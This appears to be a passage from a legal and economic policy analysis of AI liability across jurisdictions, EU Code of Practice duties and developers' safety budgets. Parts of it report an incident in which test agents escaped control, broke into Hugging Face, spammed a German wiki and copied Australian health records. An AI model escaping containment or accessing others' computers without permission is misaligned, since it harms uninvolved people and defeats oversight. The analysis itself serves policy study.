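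Even if the Act covers tests, the Commission would face another obstacle to fining developers for the July incidents. It could not fine these providers before 2 August, and EU law does not allow a penalty that did not exist when the company acted. The Commission would probably have to show that a breach continued after that date, for example that a developer still had not properly assessed the risk of further escapes. It could more easily punish a refusal to answer the requests, because the refusal would have come after 2 August.

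### The lawsuits in California

The Californian suits do not depend on whether anyone sold the model, because they rely on laws that govern a company's conduct. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices, and on the state's law against unauthorised access to computers. To show the loss required to bring the suit, it says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

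LASST's main difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. LASST answers that employees or officers caused the access either knowingly or "in willful blindness", partly by disabling safeguards and setting tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. A law California passed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but LASST still has to prove what people at OpenAI knew. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

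California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that harms a whole community, and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. He does not need to prove that OpenAI knew about a particular break-in. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, change its practices, give up profits and pay up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

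The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 losses of control once, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. If it counted a million users whom OpenAI had misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Neither the German wiki nor the Australian government would receive the money.

An order to improve containment would help people abroad more. A developer can turn off a filter for Brazil alone, but it can't guard only against escapes into California, because it doesn't know where an escaped agent will go. A California judge who ordered OpenAI to test its models more safely would therefore protect people in Germany and Australia too, though they could not ask the judge to enforce the order.

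### What victims in Germany and Australia could recover

If DSEwiki's operator and servers are in Germany, the operator could probably sue there under German law. The Product Liability Directive would not help, so the operator would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. That may be easier than in most AI cases, because OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own. But German fault law protects property much better than it protects money, so the operator would also have to persuade the court that the messages had damaged its site and not merely wasted its time.

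The loss is small. If a volunteer took one minute to check and delete each of the 18,000 messages, the work would take 300 hours, worth €9,000 at €30 an hour, and a court might not count unpaid time at all. Suing a foreign company could easily cost more than that, and in Germany the loser pays both sides' legal costs.

In Australia, the government agencies and the people whose information the agents took would have different claims. Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy without proving financial loss, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. A patient whose health records an agent copied would have to show that OpenAI knew of the danger and ignored it. California's allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack would help the patient if the warnings came before the agents reached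 the Australian data. An agency suing for negligence could recover investigation and repair costs only if a court found that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. The court would also have to decide where the wrong happened, and would apply Californian law if it chose the place where OpenAI ran its tests.

Foreign victims might also sue in American courts under American computer-crime laws. Both the Californian and federal laws let the owner of a computer claim the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, although the federal law generally requires losses of at least $5,000. But the Californian law covers knowing access and the federal law intentional access, so a foreign owner would face the same difficulty as LASST. If LASST's argument about willful blindness succeeds and an American judge agrees to hear foreign victims' cases, the argument will help them more than anything the AI Office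 has done so far.

| Law | Does the model have to be on the market? | Who could receive money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | The EU | The research exemption |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Injured individuals | The developer never sold the model |
| German fault law | No | The victim | Proving carelessness and a loss that the law protects |
| Australian privacy law | No | People whose information agents took | Proving intent or recklessness |
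| American computer-crime laws | No | Owners of the computers | Proving knowledge or intent |
| California's nuisance and unfair competition suit | No | The state | No compensation for foreigners |

Older laws on negligence, privacy and computer crime clearly apply to tests of AI models, but the European laws written for AI mostly begin to apply when a developer sells something.

### Models used only inside the developer

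A developer may use a model for years without selling it, for example to write code or help train the next model. Such a model can harm outsiders as easily as one in testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the EU AI Act can apply from the moment a developer starts using an AI system internally. It points to Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies if people use a system's output in the EU. A Californian developer whose Dublin staff work with an internal model's output might therefore come under the Act.

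Winning that argument may achieve little, because the duties to assess systemic risk and report incidents still start only when a developer places a model on the market. The preamble adds that those duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that uses an internal model to build the products it sells, or whose internal model breaks into strangers' records, would find it harder to rely on that passage. But courts use the preamble to interpret the Act's articles, and it can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

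The EU has leverage over these tests because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe. It could make safe testing of every model a condition of selling any of them. Drug regulators already do something similar when they refuse data from badly run trials, even though those trials take place before the drug goes on sale. The AI Act doesn't clearly impose such a condition, and the 2026 amendments did not add one.

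How much this gap matters depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who wants malicious code usually needs a model that someone has released, so conditions of sale cover most of the risk in the Leipzig case. A model that acts against its developer's wishes can do so before release, when it has fewer safeguards. Nobody knows what share of the total expected harm comes from testing and internal use. Suppose that this share is half in the ten-billion-dollar example, and that the European reform that raised victims' recovery from 10% to 40% covers only models on sale. If the same safety spending reduces harm both before and after release, φ rises from 0.16 to 0.19 instead of 0.22, and the reform prevents $99 million of expected harm instead of $170 million. If testing needs separate safeguards, such as better containment, the reform does not reduce that half of the harm and prevents only about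 $85 million, even if the developer applies its other safeguards worldwide.

A European rule that did cover tests should have a spillover close to 100%, compared with the 10 to 40% estimated for filters and settings, because the developer has only one set of tests to secure.

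## What foreign law implies for spending on safety

Much of the research that makes models safer resembles secure testing, because it protects people in every country at once. If researchers find a training method that makes a model more reliably refuse requests for malicious code, the developer pays for the discovery once, and the clinic in Brazil benefits as much as the one in Leipzig. A filter, by contrast, costs more as more people use it, and the developer can turn it off for one country. The effect of foreign law therefore depends on which kind of safety work it leads developers to fund.

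### Research and filters at the same price

Suppose a developer can choose a research project or a filter. Each would cost $30 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, of which 40% would fall at home, 20% in the EU and 40% elsewhere. As in the $10 billion example, victims recover 30% of their losses at home, 10% in the EU and 5% elsewhere.

The research project would let the developer avoid $32 million in claims: $24 million at home, $4 million in the EU and $4 million elsewhere. This is more than the project costs, so the developer does the research. Claims under EU law are only an eighth of the total, but without them the developer would save $28 million, less than the cost, and would drop the project. Four fifths of the harm that the project prevents would have fallen outside the EU.

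For the filter, the developer decides market by market. If the cost is divided in the same proportions as the harm, the sums look like this:

| | Cost of the filter | Claims avoided | Worth installing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | $12m | $24m | Yes |
| EU | $6m | $4m | No |
| Elsewhere | $12m | $4m | No |

If a new European law doubled what victims recover, the filter would help the developer avoid $8 million of claims in the EU. The developer would turn it on there but still leave it off elsewhere.

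On these figures, the research project is close to breaking even. If it cost $20 million, the developer would do it whatever European law required. But a dollar of expected claims from any market adds to the financial case for research, whereas it adds to the case for a filter only in the market it comes from.

Research can also make filters cheaper to run. Much of a filter's cost comes from the business a developer loses when the filter refuses legitimate requests, and a more accurate filter refuses fewer of them. A developer that has paid for the more accurate version has less reason to switch it off in Brazil.

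### What the Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the foreign rule that most directly affects spending on safety. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to the most capable models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers can confine the work to Europe more easily for some of the main duties than for others.

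| Duty | What the developer has to do | Can it confine the work to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Define levels of danger and the safeguards for each, and review them at least yearly | Yes, as a document |
| Evaluations | Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, normally with independent outside evaluators | Not if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Decision to proceed | Develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable | Partly, by withholding the model from Europe |
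| Safety measures | Choose suitable measures, such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering or limiting access | Depends on the measure |
| Security | Protect the model against theft | No |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The report, but rarely the repair |
| Resources | Give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power | Depends on what they spend it on |

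The Code largely lets developers choose their safety measures. A developer could try to satisfy the AI Office by filtering only European accounts, although that would be weak protection against attacks that cross borders.

Measure 8.2, the duty to provide resources, is the closest the Code comes to regulating safety budgets. Management has to oversee the allocation of resources that are "appropriate for the systemic risks", but the Code sets no minimum. It defines "appropriate" partly by best practice, meaning what providers of such models accept as best, so if they all spend too little, that part of the test requires little more. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Substack essay, points out that the Californian, New York and European rules all build on companies' own evaluations and frameworks.

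Official guidance has not specified how much companies must spend to meet the duty either. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these commitments, focuses on who in a company should be responsible for risk and covers resources in less depth.

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. The AI Act still binds companies that do not sign, but they have to show that they comply in some other way. Signatories can expect lighter regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines,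 according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The Commission also thinks signatories have obligations for models they don't sell in Europe. In April 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said of Anthropic's cybersecurity models, which Europeans could not yet use, that the Code obliges Anthropic to assess and reduce risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro (2026), in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). The Code's text supports this view, since signatories promise to manage risks during development as well as after release. But the Code is voluntary, so a signatory that broke this promise would mainly lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

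### Traces of the Code in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, before the Code appeared. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's measures with existing company practice in the month the Code came out. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it covers models used only inside the company (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). New York's law is similar.

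The best way to isolate the Code's influence is to look for requirements that American law lacks. One is to manage the risk of harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort an election. According to a talk published as *The EU Code of Practice*, signatories have to manage this risk by default, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills cover most of the same dangers but not large-scale manipulation.

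All three leading American developers have since added manipulation as a risk category. Google DeepMind did so in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Anthropic didn't mention manipulation when it described its new compliance framework for California's law in December 2025, but by July 2026 it listed manipulation among the risks the framework covers. Its older, voluntary policy still sets no threshold for manipulation, which suggests the company added the category to comply with a rule.

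OpenAI is a similar case. It dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The category returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document explaining how the company meets the Californian and European rules. The document describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no levels of danger for it, although it sets three for each of the other risks. OpenAI prefers to watch for manipulation after release. The Code put the risk back on OpenAI's list, but there is little sign that it led to new research.

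Other changes are easier to trace to one law or the other.

| Feature of a framework | Developer | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation as a risk | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | The Code |
| Review of model reports every six months | OpenAI, for models covered by the AI Act | The Code |
| Oversight by the board of the Irish subsidiary | OpenAI, "for EU purposes" | The Code |
| Explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Google | Probably the Code |
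| Severe harm defined as over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | OpenAI | California |
| Risks from models used internally | OpenAI, in some cases | California |

OpenAI confined two of these European features to Europe, and both concern paperwork and supervision. Google wrote its changes into the one framework it uses worldwide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by an author at GovAI, favors this over the separate compliance documents at Anthropic and OpenAI. It also criticizes Google's section on responsibilities as thin because the section doesn't explain who can block a release.

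The Code normally requires signatories to use outside evaluators or justify not doing so, whereas California only requires developers to disclose whether they used them. Yet OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside input, and Google that it will do so "as needed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found substantial variation among developers' frameworks half a year after the Code appeared. So far the Code has changed which risks developers list and who signs off on them, but these changes don't show that it led any developer to train a safer model or hire more safety researchers.

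### What developers spend

Developers publish little about their safety budgets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no budget or headcount. Most public knowledge comes from company promises and former employees. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on controlling future AI far more capable than humans. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term AI safety remained. These figures are more than two years old, and OpenAI has grown greatly since.

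Even a published budget would be hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could raise its safety budget by counting such work as safety spending. The AI Office can ask for internal figures, which would at least let it compare developers. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, begins such a comparison from public documents. It compares the Code's measures on responsibilities and resources with the frameworks of five developers, including Meta, which did not sign the Code.

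The developer in the ten-billion-dollar example spends $208 million on safety, about 1.5% of what Anthropic spent on operations in 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company spends a larger or smaller share on safety.

### Low, middle and high estimates of φ

We can use the evidence from cars, medicines and court judgments to give a range for φ, the share of harm that the developer expects to pay for, instead of a single guess. The figures are illustrative, and for all of them we assume that victims at home suffer 40% of the harm and recover 30% of their losses, so φ is 0.12 if foreigners recover nothing.

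- **Low:** all foreign victims recover 2%, which is roughly what the Canadian Vioxx settlement implies.
- **Middle:** Europeans recover 10% and others 5%, as in the ten-billion-dollar example. German car owners recovered about 8% of their total losses through Volkswagen's settlement.
- **High:** Europeans recover 20%, because the new Product Liability Directive doubles their chance of success, and others recover 10%, because their governments copy the directive or Californian courts accept more of their claims.

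The estimates have to be lower for models still in testing, because the directive doesn't apply and the operator of the German wiki would probably lose money by suing. The low estimate is that foreigners recover nothing, the middle one is that they recover 2%, and the high one assumes that ordinary fault law works as well as in the example.

| Kind of harm | No foreign liability | Low | Middle | High |
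|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, from a model on sale | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| $1 trillion, developer has $100 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $10 billion, from an unreleased model | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

For a model on sale, foreign liability adds about $10 million to the developer's $179 million in safety spending in the low case, $29 million in the middle case and $51 million in the high case. The harm this prevents depends on where the safeguards apply. In the data protection evidence, where about 20% of European improvements reached other countries, a European reform achieved 36% of its possible benefit. The table applies that proportion to filters.

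| Expected harm prevented by foreign liability | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on sale, safeguards protect everyone | $76m | $208m | $333m |
| Model on sale, mostly filters | $27m | $75m | $120m |
| Trillion-dollar disaster | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreleased model, better containment | 0 | $76m | $208m |

Without foreign liability, expected harm would be $833 million in both $10 billion cases. In the middle estimate, foreign liability prevents a quarter of that harm if the money goes into research and 9% if it goes into filters. It would prevent about $167 million of harm if the money goes into safeguards trained into the model, assuming three quarters of the benefit spreads, as the solder evidence suggests. Foreign law is weaker for unreleased models, but containment protects everyone, so the middle estimate for them is about the same as for filters.

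The zeros for the trillion-dollar disaster depend on the developer's wealth. A developer with about $200 billion, roughly what Anthropic holds in cash and short-term investments, could pay the $120 billion of home claims and have $80 billion left for foreign claims, which could raise φ from 0.12 to as much as 0.20. But a developer would probably abandon its European business rather than pay claims that large, so the low estimate is more realistic for a disaster of this size, even for a rich developer.

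For models on sale, the evidence supports a value between the low and middle estimates. Merck and Volkswagen both paid foreigners far less than Americans, even though experts could measure the defects in their products. AI victims would often first have to find out which model harmed them.

### How the largest fine compares

The largest fine the Commission could impose on Anthropic in 2026, 3% of its 2025 revenue, was about $138 million. Suppose the AI Office asked a developer of that size to spend another $29 million on safety, the amount foreign liability adds in the middle case. A developer that cared only about money would comply if it thought refusing carried at least a 21% chance of the maximum fine. The threat of a fine can therefore lead to as much extra safety spending as foreign liability does, even if the maximum fine isn't very likely.

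The maximum fine was less able to secure the best outcome for society. In the ten-billion-dollar example, spending the socially best amount costs the developer $99 million after subtracting the claims it avoids, so the chance of the maximum fine would have to be at least 72% for that spending to be worthwhile. In the trillion-dollar example, the net cost is about $140 million, slightly more than the fine, so even a certain fine would not have been enough.

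Both thresholds fall sharply in 2027. Anthropic's 2026 revenue raises the ceiling above $1 billion, so a 10% chance of the maximum fine would be enough in the ten-billion-dollar example and 14% in the trillion-dollar one. But a fine near the maximum is unlikely. The Commission's 2025 fines on Apple and Meta were less than 2% of their ceilings, and even at 2% Anthropic would owe about $20 million, less than the $29 million of extra spending. If fines are that small, the threat of restricting or withdrawing a model matters more, and it has become more credible since developers stopped holding models back from Europe.

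To use either threat, the AI Office has to decide what to ask for. It can easily show that a developer skipped an evaluation, but it would be much harder to show that the developer had too few safety staff for the risk, because no rule defines the right number.

### More documents, same budget

Developers may meet the Code by moving staff from research to paperwork. For each model, a signatory has to write a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the tests it ran and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. It has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, and keep detailed documentation for ten years.

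Diverting even a small share of safety spending to paperwork could do considerable damage. If the developer in the ten-billion-dollar example kept its budget at $208 million and moved a tenth of it from useful work to paperwork, expected harm would rise from $625 million to $769 million, or 23%. A developer that could hire more people would avoid this by paying for the paperwork on top of the useful work, which would still be worth its cost. The danger is greatest when the work is limited by a shortage of experienced researchers, because a company can't quickly replace them and they are often the only people able to write the reports.

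Some of the paperwork is useful. To justify a release, the developer has to describe the conditions under which its own reasoning would fail, which may reveal a flaw in time to fix it. The reports can also help victims in court, although this gives developers a reason to write less candidly. The Code tries to limit duplication by letting companies rely on earlier assessments that remain valid. American and European rules also require much of the same content, so one set of tests can satisfy both.

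### Rivals that escape the rule

Stricter safeguards can drive customers to a less careful competitor. The AI Act applies to every company that sells a covered model in Europe, so signatories run little risk of losing customers there to Meta. The risk is greater from companies with no European business to lose, especially those that release models for anyone to download, and from any rival in markets where European law does not apply.

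If customers move to a rival, the effect on total harm depends on how careless the rival is. In the ten-billion-dollar example, a European condition of sale cut expected harm from $625 million to $100 million. Suppose harm is proportional to use, and the rival spends nothing on safety and would cause $5 billion of expected harm with the same number of users. The reduction in harm disappears once 11% of use has moved to the rival. If the rival is as careful as the developer was before the European condition, the reduction shrinks as customers leave but disappears only when all of them have gone.

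A careless rival could also lead developers to lower their own standards. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*). The Code has a similar but narrower exception, under which a signatory need not protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already free to download.

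Customers are most likely to leave over safeguards they notice, such as a filter that refuses legitimate requests. They have less reason to leave over better containment of tests or a training method that blocks malicious code without refusing harmless work. Developing these less noticeable safeguards still takes staff and computing power away from improving the product. But using them loses the developer few customers in Brazil, so it has little to gain by withholding them there.
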